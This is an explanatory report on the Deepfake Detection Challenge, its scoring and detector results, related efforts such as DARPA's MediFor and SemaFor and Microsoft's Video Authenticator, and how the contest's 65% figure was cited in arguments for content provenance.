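# The Deepfake Detection Challenge and the shift from detection toward content provenance

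## What the Deepfake Detection Challenge tested and what it found

Facebook and several partners ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest for software that recognises deepfakes, in 2019 and 2020. A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with a neural network, a program that learns from examples. The challenge used the word only for videos in which one person's face had replaced another's. Entrants competed for $1 million by building detectors, programs that estimate from a file's content alone how likely it is to be fake. Facebook reported that the winner scored 65.18% on clips no entrant had seen. Supporters of a different approach, provenance (a record of where a media file came from and how it was changed), later cited that figure as evidence against relying on detection.

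### How face swaps and detectors work

Most of the fakes in the challenge came from a type of network called an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from those numbers. To put Anna's face on Ben's body, a forger trains one encoder on pictures of both people, but a separate decoder for each. Because the encoder is shared, it tends to capture what the two faces have in common, such as lighting and pose, while each decoder captures the look of one person. The forger then runs a frame of Ben through the encoder and sends the result to Anna's decoder, which produces Anna's face in Ben's pose and lighting, ready to blend back into the frame. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020), the organisers' account of the contest, puts the training time for one pair of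 people at about a day on a single graphics processor.

Detectors learn from clips labeled real or fake. In *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II*, Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias described how their team at IQT Labs built its entry. They took ten frames a second from the first three seconds of each video, cut out the faces, and fed them to an image network already trained on ordinary photographs. The network returns a probability that the face is fake. Training compares that probability with the label and adjusts the network to reduce the error, over many thousands of examples. The simplest way to judge a whole video is to average the probabilities for several frames.

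A network trained this way will use whatever separates the real training clips from the fake ones, which may be a quirk of one face-swapping program rather than a trace that all fakes share. The organisers designed the contest around generalisation, which is how well a detector works on kinds of fakes and footage absent from its training data.

### The contest and its clips

Facebook, since renamed Meta, announced the challenge on September 5, 2019, together with Microsoft, academics from eight universities and the Partnership on AI, a research and advocacy organisation whose members include technology companies. Amazon Web Services had joined by the time the challenge opened on December 11, according to Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019). Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, hosted the entries and a running leaderboard.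 Entries closed on March 31, 2020, and Facebook announced the winners on June 12 in *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). First place received half of the $1 million in prize money, and winners had to publish their code.

Earlier collections of deepfakes were small, and most used footage of people who had never agreed to appear in them. Facebook paid 3,426 actors, who agreed to have their faces altered, and had them filmed indoors and outdoors without professional lighting. Only 960 of them appear in the finished dataset because time and computing power ran short. The organisers paired people who looked alike, which gave better swaps, and trained 6,683 face-swap models. They used several techniques besides the autoencoder, including some that gave poor results, to represent low-effort fakes.

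Dolhansky and colleagues divided the actors so that nobody in a test clip also appeared in the training clips:

| Set | Clips | Share fake | Actors | Footage | Clips with disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 84% | 486 | Made for the contest | None |
| Public test set | 4,000 | 50% | 214 | Made for the contest | About 79% |
| Hidden test set | 10,000 | 50% | 260 | Half made for the contest, half from the internet | About 79% |

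The leaderboard showed entrants' scores on the public test set during the contest. Prizes were based on scores on the hidden test set, which Facebook called the black box set. Entrants never saw this set, so they submitted their code and the organisers ran it.

The organisers altered clips to imitate what happens to videos online and what a forger might do on purpose. Some alterations added blur or noise, lowered the resolution or changed the frame rate. Others laid moving text, shapes or unrelated faces over the picture. The hidden set also included dog mask and flower crown filters like those in social media apps. The flower crown caused larger errors than the dog mask, even though the crown covers part of the forehead and the mask covers the nose and mouth. The organisers also put the logos of deepfake YouTube channels on genuine clips only, to expose any detector that had learned to treat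 the logos as a sign of a fake.

The half of the hidden set that Facebook made tested entrants on new faces and some new disguises, but used face-swap methods they had already seen. The other half came from the internet and was made by unknown people using unknown tools.

### The scores

The challenge ranked entries by log loss, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. For each clip, the detector outputs a probability p that the clip is fake. The penalty is −ln(p) if the clip is fake and −ln(1 − p) if it is genuine, and the score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives a score of about 0.693. The penalty on a fake clip is about 0.01 for an answer of 99% but 4.6 for an answer of 1%, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many good answers.

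Only 60% of the final submissions from 2,114 teams scored 0.69 or better, so roughly four in ten did no better than a program that always answers 50%. Selim Seferbekov, a machine learning engineer at the mapping company Mapbox, won with a score of 0.42798, and second place was 0.0004 behind.

Facebook converted the results into percentages, giving 82.56% for the best model on the public test set and 65.18% for the winner on the hidden one. The two figures belong to different models, though people often quote them as a fall from 82 to 65. Seferbekov, the winner, had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard. The other four prize-winners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th, so a high rank on the public set was a poor guide to the exact order on the hidden one.

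The top two teams in the preliminary standings scored better than Seferbekov but lost their places because Facebook said their use of outside training data broke the rules. According to Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020), the leading team, All Faces Are Real, had used YouTube videos under a licence that allows reuse, but Facebook wanted permission from the individuals in them. The team could not identify those people, so it could not ask them.

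Sources differ on what the winner's 65.18% score measures. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*, interpreted it as the share of all videos, real or fake, that the winner classified correctly. Skibba (2020), in *Accuracy Eludes Competitors in Facebook Deepfake Detection Challenge*, interpreted it as the share of deepfakes that the winner detected. Facebook first called the number "accuracy", then called it "average precision", which is a different quantity, in Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020).

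The 65.18% figure for Seferbekov's winning detector is very probably the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, rather than its share of correct verdicts. Its log loss was 0.42798, and e<sup>−0.42798</sup> is 0.6518. Its share of correct verdicts was probably higher. In *Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC*, Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay reran the winning detectors on the 5,000 hidden clips that Facebook had made and later released, and Seferbekov's was right on 92.68% of them. To be right on only 65.18% of all 10,000 clips, it would have had to score about 38% on the half taken from the internet. Even 50% on that half, the level of a coin toss, would have brought it to about 71% overall.

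### What the winners did

Seferbekov's detector scores a video frame by frame. According to *A prize winning solution for DFDC challenge*, a copy of his project notes on Ecosyste.ms, it takes 32 frames, finds the faces with a standard face-finding program, and passes each face, with a margin around it, to EfficientNet-B7, then among the best image-recognition networks available. The final entry combined seven such networks. If enough frames looked strongly fake, the program averaged only the scores of those frames. In an early version with a smaller network, that rule cut the log loss on the public set from 0.25 to 0.22. The rule also pushes predictions towards the extremes, which raises the log loss sharply whenever the network is wrong.

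During training, Seferbekov blanked out parts of the faces so that the network could not rely on one area, such as the eyes. Similarly, the second-placed team used a second network to choose which parts to crop or drop, and the third-placed team blended real frames with their fake counterparts. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias concluded that handling the training data in these ways mattered more than the choice of network. All five winners used only the images. Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias's own entry also analysed the soundtrack and the images' frequency patterns, but its log loss rose from 0.44 on the public set to 0.56 on the hidden one.

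None of them used classical forensic methods, such as looking for the noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in its images. Meta suggested that either such methods do not help with this task or few of the entrants knew them, but the contest results cannot show which is true.

### Where the detectors failed

Dolhansky and colleagues broke down the log loss of the top five by type of clip:

| Team | All hidden clips | Made for the contest | From the internet |
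|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| WM | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
| NtechLab | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
| The Medics | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

The overall score averages two very different results. The winner did well on contest footage, despite new faces and disguises. On internet footage, its log loss was close to 0.693, the score for predicting 50% every time, and NtechLab's was slightly worse than guessing.

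A detector that is usually right can still have a log loss near 0.693, the score for guessing, if it is far too confident when it is wrong. Trabelsi and colleagues found such a case when they tested the winning detectors on 2,000 clips from FaceForensics++, an older collection that was not part of the contest. Seferbekov's detector had a log loss of 0.6802 on those clips but classified 75% of them correctly.

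Measures based only on how a detector ranks clips, ignoring its confidence, support the same conclusion. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best value on the internet clips was 0.734, which is weak but better than guessing. The winner's most confident alarms were also reliable. With the threshold set so strictly that it flagged only a tenth of the internet fakes, 98% of the clips it flagged were fake, but this fell to 54% when the threshold was loose enough to catch nine-tenths of them.

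Across the whole field, detectors that did well on contest clips tended to do well on internet clips too. The organisers, Dolhansky and colleagues, took this as evidence that training on their dataset carries over to real deepfakes. But the trend gives little help in choosing among good detectors, because the order nearly reverses within the top five. This is partly arithmetic, since entries with almost equal totals must lose on one half what they gain on the other. Still, someone choosing by contest clips alone would have picked NtechLab, which did worst of the five on internet clips.

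Seferbekov's winning detector did somewhat better in an independent test. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) reports its results on a separate collection of deepfakes that had circulated online. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are fake, was 71%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81%. These figures imply that its recall, the share of fakes it flagged, was about 94%, so it missed few fakes but raised many false alarms.

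Researchers still use the challenge's data to test newer detectors. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) includes it among twelve datasets for testing a detector on unfamiliar data, and reports high results on it. Such results are hard to compare with the 2020 figure because Facebook never released the half of the hidden test set that came from the internet, where the winners did badly.

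### From a balanced test to real traffic

Half the clips in each test set were fake. On a social network, the base rate (the share of fakes among everything a detector checks) is far lower. Dolhansky and colleagues thought it might be under one in a million. At such rates, a detector that wrongly flags even a small share of genuine videos produces more false alarms than there are fakes. Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, told Skibba that false positives are the main problem.

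Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues (2019), in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*, had proposed a measure for this before the contest opened, which they called weighted precision:

wP = TP / (TP + αFP)

TP is the number of fakes the detector flags in the test, and FP is the number of genuine videos it flags. Real traffic has α times as many genuine videos per fake as the test set, so multiplying FP by α scales the false alarms up to what they would be in practice.

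If one video in 1,000 is fake, there are 999 genuine videos for each fake, so α is 999 for a test set with equal numbers of both. On a test set of 1,000 fakes and 1,000 genuine clips, a detector that is right 99% of the time on each kind flags 990 fakes and 10 genuine clips. Its weighted precision is wP = 990 / (990 + 999 × 10), or about 9%, which means about ten in eleven alarms are false. A detector that is right 65% of the time, the common reading of the contest result, flags 650 fakes and 350 genuine clips. Its weighted precision is about 0.2%, or one fake in more than 500 alarms. If only one video in a million were fake, even the 99% detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each fake it found.

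The example assumes equal error rates on fakes and genuine clips. An operator can set a stricter threshold, which makes the detector raise fewer false alarms but miss more fakes. At its strictest published setting, the winning detector would miss nine fakes in ten, and if one clip in 1,000 were fake, about 5% of the clips it flagged would be fake. This estimate assumes that half of the internet clips in the test were fake, and it is rough because it rests on about five false alarms.

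The organisers did not use weighted precision to choose the winners because its values were very small and changed sharply with each additional false alarm. They also noted that log loss suits a different use, in which experts have already identified a suspicious video and want the detector's score as further evidence. Fakes are much more common among such videos. If half of them are fake, the 99% detector's alarms are right 99% of the time.

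## Other detection efforts: MediFor, SemaFor, Video Authenticator and later tests

In 2016, three years before Facebook announced its contest, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began paying for tools to help analysts judge suspicious images and videos. It did so first through the Media Forensics (MediFor) programme and then through Semantic Forensics (SemaFor). Microsoft announced its own tool, Video Authenticator, in September 2020, three months after Facebook named the contest's winners.

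| Effort | What it takes in | What it checks | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The challenge | A video clip | Mostly traces of face swapping in the frames | The probability that the clip is fake |
| MediFor | An image or video | Pixels, physics and agreement with outside facts | One integrity score, with details of the edits |
| SemaFor | Text, images, sound and video, alone or together | Whether the parts fit each other and the claimed source | Scores and evidence on falsification, source and intent |
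| Video Authenticator | A photo or video | The seam around a swapped face, and faint fading or grey areas | A percentage for the photo, or for each frame |

### MediFor

Besides face swaps, MediFor covered alterations such as cutting frames from a video, pasting an object from one photo into another or changing the exposure. According to DARPA's *Media Forensics*, the agency wanted a single platform that would detect such changes, determine how they were made and assess the image or video as a whole.

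Matt Turek, who managed the programme, described three kinds of check, including digital and physical integrity, in a talk covered by GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI*. Digital integrity checks test whether the pixels are consistent with each other. A patch from another photo may have a different noise pattern from its surroundings. Physical integrity checks test whether the scene obeys the laws of physics. Shadows should match the light, and a moving boat should leave the right kind of wake.

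An item has semantic integrity if it agrees with outside facts, such as the weather. MediFor's researchers matched photos that had reliable metadata (information stored with a file, such as the time and place of the picture) with weather records, and used them to train a network to estimate temperature and humidity from the pixels alone. An analyst can then check a photo's claimed time and place by comparing the network's estimates with the weather record.

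Each detector returned an integrity score, and another program combined the scores into one. Turek explained in GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* that analysts could then start with the items that scored lowest. The idea was that a forger who gets the pixels right may still get the shadows or the weather wrong.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, ran four rounds of tests for MediFor between 2017 and 2020. The people who altered the test files logged their edits, so NIST knew what had changed and where. *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best detector in the final round had a ROC-AUC of 0.814 on 20,000 images (guessing would score 0.5).

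The best detector that used only the video itself reached 0.921, but it caught only 26.9% of altered videos at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones. With metadata as well, the best system reached 0.987 and caught 93.9% at the same false alarm rate. That system is more useful to an analyst who has the original file than to one who has a copy without its metadata. Even the better system would be unreliable on ordinary traffic. If one video in 1,000 were altered, only about one alarm in 54 would be correct.

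These scores are for single detectors, not for the combined integrity score. They are also hard to compare with the challenge's results, because NIST tested many kinds of edit. NIST ranked ten kinds of video edit by ease of detection, and face swaps came eighth, although the clips could also contain other edits.

Two years earlier, the best score on altered video was only 0.59, according to *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2020). Detectors probably improved in between, but NIST also changed the test videos, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

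MediFor's detectors were much worse at locating an edit than at detecting that there was one. NIST scored location on a scale where 0 means no relation between the marked area and the altered one, and 1 means a perfect match. In 2020 the best scores were 0.247 for images and 0.003 for finding the altered stretch of a video.

NIST also tested whether software could reconstruct a photo's provenance without any attached record, by searching a large collection for the photo's sources and altered copies. In 2018 the collection held a million images. The best system found 90% of the related images within its first 300 results, but scored only 0.57 out of 1 for working out which image came from which.

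MediFor received $17.5 million in fiscal year 2019 and $5.3 million in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2020). The program ended in fiscal year 2021.

### SemaFor

SemaFor started in 2020 and concentrated on errors of meaning. DARPA's *SemaFor* explains that the program did so because a little more data, computing power or programming is often enough for forgers to fool detectors that rely on statistical traces. The image generators of the time also made mistakes of meaning, such as giving a face two different earrings. A defender needs to find only one or a few such mistakes, so a forger has to get every detail right.

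This argument holds only if generators keep making mistakes that software can find and genuine material rarely contains similar ones. But a real news story may carry an old photo, and software may misread a picture and report a conflict that does not exist. DARPA knew software could misread pictures this way and asked bidders how they would deal with it.

Turek (2019), in *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, used an invented news story to show bidders what he wanted. The story, supposedly by Bob Smith of NewsWire, describes a violent crowd protesting at the US Capitol on a rainy day. In the accompanying recording, a speaker welcomes a cheering crowd on a "beautiful spring day". The programme wanted software to answer three questions about such a story:

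- **Detection:** has someone falsified it? The text and the recording disagree about both the weather and the mood of the crowd.
- **Attribution:** does it come from the claimed source? Smith normally writes about technology, the vocabulary suggests another author, and NewsWire uses pictures differently.
- **Characterisation:** did someone falsify it to do harm? The evidence includes the number of conflicts, the unsupported word "violent" and the false claim to come from a trusted news organisation.

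Characterisation is the most ambitious of these, because the file does not record the forger's intent. A satirical story, like a malicious one, might contain inconsistencies and borrow the name of a real newspaper. Turek's slides listed judging intent automatically among the things no existing tool could do.

Before the work began, DARPA set the programme a first target of catching 80% of falsified items while wrongly flagging 10% of genuine ones. Its target for the final phase was to catch 90% and wrongly flag 5%.

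DARPA chose teams led by Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley, to write SemaFor's algorithms (DARPA, 2021). Lockheed Martin led the effort to combine them into one system that would explain its findings to analysts. SemaFor received $19.7 million in fiscal year 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021).

SemaFor ended in September 2024. According to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), many of its tools are in a public repository, and the agency has been passing the technology to other parts of the government and working with companies to sell it. One of those companies is Aptima (Biometric Update, *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*).

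DARPA also handed SemaFor's open contest, AI FORCE, to the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes. Entrants build software that distinguishes wholly AI-generated images from authentic ones, including authentic images edited by ordinary means.

### Video Authenticator

Microsoft's tool, Video Authenticator, was closer to the contest entries. A swapped face and its surroundings were produced differently, so colour, sharpness or noise may change slightly where they meet. In *New steps to combat disinformation*, Microsoft executives Burt and Horvitz said that the tool detects this blending boundary, along with faint fading or grey areas that people may not notice.

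As a video plays, the tool estimates the percentage chance that each frame has been artificially altered. Viewers can see which moments look suspicious, whereas contest entries returned one number for the whole clip. But a wholly generated video has no pasted face, and so no boundary of this kind to detect.

Microsoft trained Video Authenticator on the older FaceForensics++ collection and tested it on the challenge's data. Testing on a separate collection checks generalisation better than holding back part of the training collection. But Burt and Horvitz did not give the result, so readers cannot tell from their announcement how the tool compares with the contest entries.

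Microsoft first gave the tool to news outlets, political campaigns and others involved in elections, and did not release it to the public. It distributed the tool through Reality Defender 2020, a project of the AI Foundation in San Francisco, whose staff were to explain the limits of detection to them. Microsoft expected fakes to beat detectors in the long run and presented the tool as short-term help for that year's US election. Limited access also makes it harder for forgers to test their fakes against a detector, although Burt and Horvitz did not give this as a reason.

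### Detectors on deepfakes from 2024

The British government later ran its own Deepfake Detection Challenge, separate from Facebook's. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed test of how well detectors work on deepfakes in circulation. It uses material that people flagged as possibly fake in 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free non-profit detection service. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

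Seven people labeled the items. They searched for original footage, read fact-checkers' reports and looked for signs such as lip movements that did not match the speech. They left out any item they could not classify.

The researchers tested nine open-source detectors, three for each medium, and then retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial detectors. The table shows the best ROC-AUC in each group:

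| Medium | Open-source, as released | Open-source, retrained | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The best open-source video detector, GenConViT, had averaged 0.96 on four older collections, including the challenge's own data. The other two video detectors scored 0.50 and 0.51 on the 2024 videos, no better than guessing. Chandra and colleagues report an average fall of 50% for video, but their listed scores work out to about 41%. Both figures are severe, since a detector that fell 50% from a perfect score would be guessing.

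Commercial detectors did better. The best correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio recordings and 82% of images. The audio figure may be too high, because the labelers sometimes required two commercial detectors to agree before marking a recording as fake. In the image test, 99% of the items the best commercial detector flagged were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. Nearly two-thirds of the test images were fake, so a larger share of its flags would be wrong in ordinary traffic, where fakes are rarer.

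Chandra and colleagues estimated that human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, which no commercial detector managed. They did not test any analysts, but based the estimate on how often the head of the labeling team agreed with the existing labels when rechecking about a tenth of the items. This method would miss any item that was labeled wrong both times. The labelers could also search the web for the original, while the detectors had only the file.

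The collection is not typical of social media either. People often submitted an item because they could not tell whether it was real, which probably made the test harder than average. Leaving out items the labelers could not classify probably made it easier.

### Why detectors fail on fakes in circulation

Part of the drop came from new generators. GenConViT and another video detector were 21.3% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models (such as OpenAI's video generator Sora), which create pictures by gradually removing noise. Retraining cut the gap to 5.4%, so most of it came from a lack of such clips in the training data. But the retraining data included fakes from the same year as the test, so this does not show how well the detectors would do on the next year's fakes. The collection also contains no clips from video generators released after 2024.

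Many video detectors assume that a clip is entirely real or entirely fake, and that any alteration is in the face. Before retraining, they were 17.4% less accurate on clips with changes outside the face, such as altered objects or bodies. The gap grew to 35.5% after retraining.

Compression and reposting can also erase the small traces that detectors use. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) describes cases from a rapid response service that the human rights organisation WITNESS runs for journalists and fact-checkers. In one, a video that supposedly showed the Philippine president taking cocaine was too poor in quality for the detection tools to work. In contrast, the tools work well on clips like a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president, who speaks straight to the camera with clear sound.

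These cases do not show how much compression reduces accuracy, and NIST's 2020 tests suggest that the effect varies. Among six ways of processing altered videos, detectors did worst with a simulated Instagram upload. Yet they did better on simulated Facebook uploads than on uncompressed copies, possibly because some detectors treat signs of recompression as signs of editing.

NIST also used blurred images to test deliberate evasion. Detectors did worse when the forger added a camera's sensor noise to the blurred image, and worse still when they also imitated a particular camera model. These methods existed by 2020, and they work against the kind of pixel-level evidence that MediFor's digital checks used.

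It is harder to tell how much evasion contributed to the 2024 results. Background music made the retrained audio detectors 17.9% less accurate and caused them to miss more fakes. Forgers often add music, but so do people who post genuine clips, and the recordings do not show whether anyone added it to fool a detector.

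## How the result was used to argue for provenance

Adobe, Microsoft and several news organisations were already working on provenance when Facebook published the challenge's results in June 2020. Supporters could then cite the 65% figure when they argued that detection is an arms race. "Arms race" covers at least three arguments, and the challenge did not test them equally.

### Provenance work before the result

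The arms-race argument is older than the challenge. In June 2018 WITNESS and First Draft, a project at Harvard that studied misinformation, brought together thirty technologists, researchers and journalists to discuss faked media. WITNESS's summary of the meeting, *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018), described an "ongoing arms race" between forgers and detectors and reported that researchers disagreed about who would win. Detection was easier than forgery at the time, and the summary predicted that detectors would keep up, perhaps after a delay, if they had enough examples of each new kind of fake. Even so, its list of next steps began with provenance research, which tracks the origin and edits of media.

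Microsoft's work began in early 2019. In a blog post for Microsoft (2021), Eric Horvitz, its chief scientific officer, recalled showing deepfakes of political leaders to the director of a news organisation in Davos, who asked what anyone could do about them. Horvitz then sketched a way to certify a video from the camera to the viewer's screen, and gathered a team of engineers to design it.

The BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada had their own provenance project, and The New York Times had another. Aythora, Burke‐Agüero and colleagues write in *Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing* that the groups learned of each other largely through Partnership on AI events, notably one in London in May 2019. Facebook announced its contest four months later.

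In November 2019 Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, launched the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) with The New York Times Company and Twitter. They aimed to create an industry standard for attribution that would let creators identify themselves and disclose how much they had altered their work. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) mentioned neither deepfakes nor the challenge.

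Horvitz's team had been much blunter about detection in January 2020, five months before the contest result. *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020) described the team's system, Authentication of Media via Provenance. The team wrote that they believed detection might help in the short term but was "destined to fail" as fakes improved, and that soon neither people nor algorithms would reliably tell fake from real.

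The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, The New York Times and Microsoft combined their efforts as Project Origin, though accounts of the date differ. Horvitz placed it in 2020, and Ellis (2021), in *Project Origin*, marked its first anniversary in March 2021, which suggests it began around March 2020. A BBC page gives 2018, which is hard to reconcile with Horvitz's account that Microsoft's own work began only in 2019. The 2018 date may refer to an earlier project by one of the partners. Both 2018 and March 2020 are before the contest result.

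### How the number entered the argument

When Facebook announced the result on June 12, 2020, it suggested looking beyond the images themselves and wrote that context, provenance and other signals "may be the way to improve deepfake detection models". Facebook proposed provenance as extra evidence for detectors, whereas the AMP team expected it to take over when detectors failed.

In August, the CAI published its white paper, *The Content Authenticity Initiative*, in which Rosenthol, Parsons and colleagues argued that restoring trust would take detection, education and attribution together. They predicted "an escalating arms race" in which detectors would struggle to keep pace with forgers, but gave no accuracy figures to support this. In *CAI Achieves Milestone*, the CAI's director, Andy Parsons, called existing work on detection important and asked whether the public should not also have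 a way to learn who made a picture and how it had changed.

In a September post, Burt and Horvitz wrote that fakes would inevitably beat conventional detectors because the AI that produces them can keep learning. They did not cite the 65% figure either, although Microsoft had helped launch the challenge and tested Video Authenticator on its data. They also announced software that Project Origin would use to attach signed records to media and check them.

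In *An Introduction to the Content Authenticity Initiative*, a talk given to a conference on photo metadata on October 13, 2020, Parsons (2020) showed a slide that called detection a long-term challenge "because it leads to an arms race". The slide's next sentence gave the accuracy achieved in the Deepfake Detection Challenge as 65% and described that as well short of what was needed. The slide didn't connect the two statements, but an audience could easily take the figure as a measure of how detection was faring in the arms race. The figure also probably understates the winner's accuracy.

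Three slides later, under the heading "Why now?", Parsons gave a different reason for the CAI. In May 2019 a video circulated in which Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed drunk, and Facebook refused to take it down. Someone had only slowed the footage, so even an accurate face-swap detector would have had no swapped face to find.

In February 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, the chip companies Arm and Intel, and Truepic, which develops secure photo capture for smartphones, founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to C2PA (2021), the coalition brought together the technical specifications of the CAI and Project Origin, while those two groups continued to promote adoption. Their work was complementary, since Project Origin had concentrated on the path from publisher to audience, and Adobe and others on the path from the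 camera to the newsroom.

Truepic's chief executive, Jeffrey McGregor, said at the launch that provenance was the only viable long-term solution. His claim went further than the CAI's white paper, and Truepic had a commercial interest in provenance. Neither McGregor nor the other founders quoted in the announcement cited the challenge.

The result strengthened the case for provenance that engineers and publishers had already made. It gave them a simple figure from a large public test, run by a company that wanted detection to work. It is harder to tell how many people the result persuaded, because the boldest predictions that detection would fail either came before it or did not use it.

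### Organisations that worked on both

The Partnership on AI set up a committee on media integrity, and WITNESS's *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs* describes oversight of the challenge as its first project. According to Leibowicz (2019), in *On AI & Media Integrity*, the committee helped to shape the contest's scoring, leaderboard and entry requirements, and the rules on access to the finished detectors. Four of the nine organisations she listed as members also formed Project Origin:

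| Organisation | Part in the challenge | Part in provenance work |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Helped launch it; advised through the committee | Designed AMP; helped found Project Origin and C2PA |
| BBC | Advised through the committee | Helped found Project Origin and C2PA |
| CBC/Radio-Canada | Advised through the committee | Helped found Project Origin |
| The New York Times | Advised through the committee | Helped found the CAI and Project Origin |
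| WITNESS | Advised through the committee | Helped write the CAI white paper |

Some of the same people also worked on more than one provenance project. Paul England, the first author of the AMP paper, helped write the CAI white paper with colleagues from the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the universities that had advised Facebook on the contest, also co-wrote the white paper.

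Disappointment with the contest is unlikely to have driven these organisations from detection to provenance, because they were pursuing both at once. Adobe is the main exception, since it led the CAI but did not organise the challenge and was not listed as a committee member.

### What "arms race" means

Facebook saw the problem in much the same way but reached a different conclusion. In a September 2020 company post, its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, called detection "a constant game of cat and mouse". He said that Facebook had created the challenge because researchers' advances were helping people make deepfakes while few researchers worked on detecting them. Schroepfer saw falling behind as a reason to invest more in detectors. He told reporters that Facebook had put roughly $10 million into the project, according to VentureBeat.

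Whether to abandon the race between deepfake generators and detectors depends on why detectors would lose and whether more data, money or secrecy could prevent it, not just on the fact that a race exists.

### Training fakes against detectors

Aythora and colleagues argued that detection might work only for a short time, because forgers could use detectors to improve their fakes. Some image generators already learn in a similar way, by competing with a second network that tries to recognise their output. If this argument is right, publishing a better detector also helps forgers produce better fakes.

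Testing this argument would take several rounds in which forgers respond to a detector, its makers respond to the new fakes, and someone measures the results each time. The challenge had no such rounds. The hidden test set stayed the same whatever the entrants submitted, and Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) point out in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* that the videos taken from real users were not made to evade detection. The organisers altered some clips as a forger might, but they applied the changes at random rather than targeting the weaknesses of any entry.

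The fakes in the challenge were fixed, so only the entrants could adapt. Schroepfer told reporters that the first serious entries scored about 59% and the best eventually reached 82%, the figure for the public test set. Detectors scored much lower on the hidden set because they generalised poorly, which is a serious weakness but not evidence that forgers had overtaken them.

A supporter of the arms-race argument could reply, plausibly, that a detector that fails against people who are not trying to fool it will do worse against people who are. According to Meta, researchers from three universities stress-tested the winning detectors after the contest and presented ways to make them miss fakes and raise false alarms. But those tests were separate from the 65% result, and because they covered only the attacks, they could not show how well the detectors would do once their makers had responded.

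Later evidence fits the view that detectors lag behind new fakes but can catch up. In tests on fakes from 2024, retraining restored much of the accuracy that older detectors had lost, as predicted in the summary of the 2018 meeting. A delay can still do great harm if a fake appears just before an election, but more data and faster retraining could shorten it. That effort would be pointless if detection were bound to fail.

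### Sharing detectors

Leibowicz and colleagues raised a related problem, which they called the detection dilemma: the more accessible a detector becomes, the easier it is to evade. Keeping it secret protects it from forgers but also keeps it from journalists and human rights groups who need it. After consulting ten people from the media, civil society and industry, they compared five levels of access:

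| Who has access | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the trained detector | Determined forgers can hide the traces it looks for |
| Anyone can check files with it, almost without limit | Determined forgers will eventually get past it |
| Anyone can read the design, but must train it themselves | Evasion may take much more effort |
| Only approved users can check files with it | Trusted groups can share results at little cost to its effectiveness |
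| One organisation uses it privately | Forgers have the least to work with, but it still misses unfamiliar kinds of fake |

They used the challenge to illustrate the last of these. The team that led on the public test set, with about 83%, scored about 57% on the hidden set and fell to 905th place. Leibowicz and colleagues attributed the poor scores to clips from real users, although half of the hidden set was footage made for the contest. Wide access to detectors cannot explain the scores, because the forgers never had a chance to study the entries.

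The Partnership on AI had recognised the dilemma before the result. In March 2020, Leibowicz (2020), in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, called for giving journalists, fact-checkers and others outside the largest technology companies better access to detectors, while keeping the tools from people trying to evade detection. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) describes a compromise from the Partnership's report, in which developers would publish their research and give trusted groups the code immediately, but wait six to twelve months before releasing the code to everyone. The delay would give detectors only a temporary advantage.

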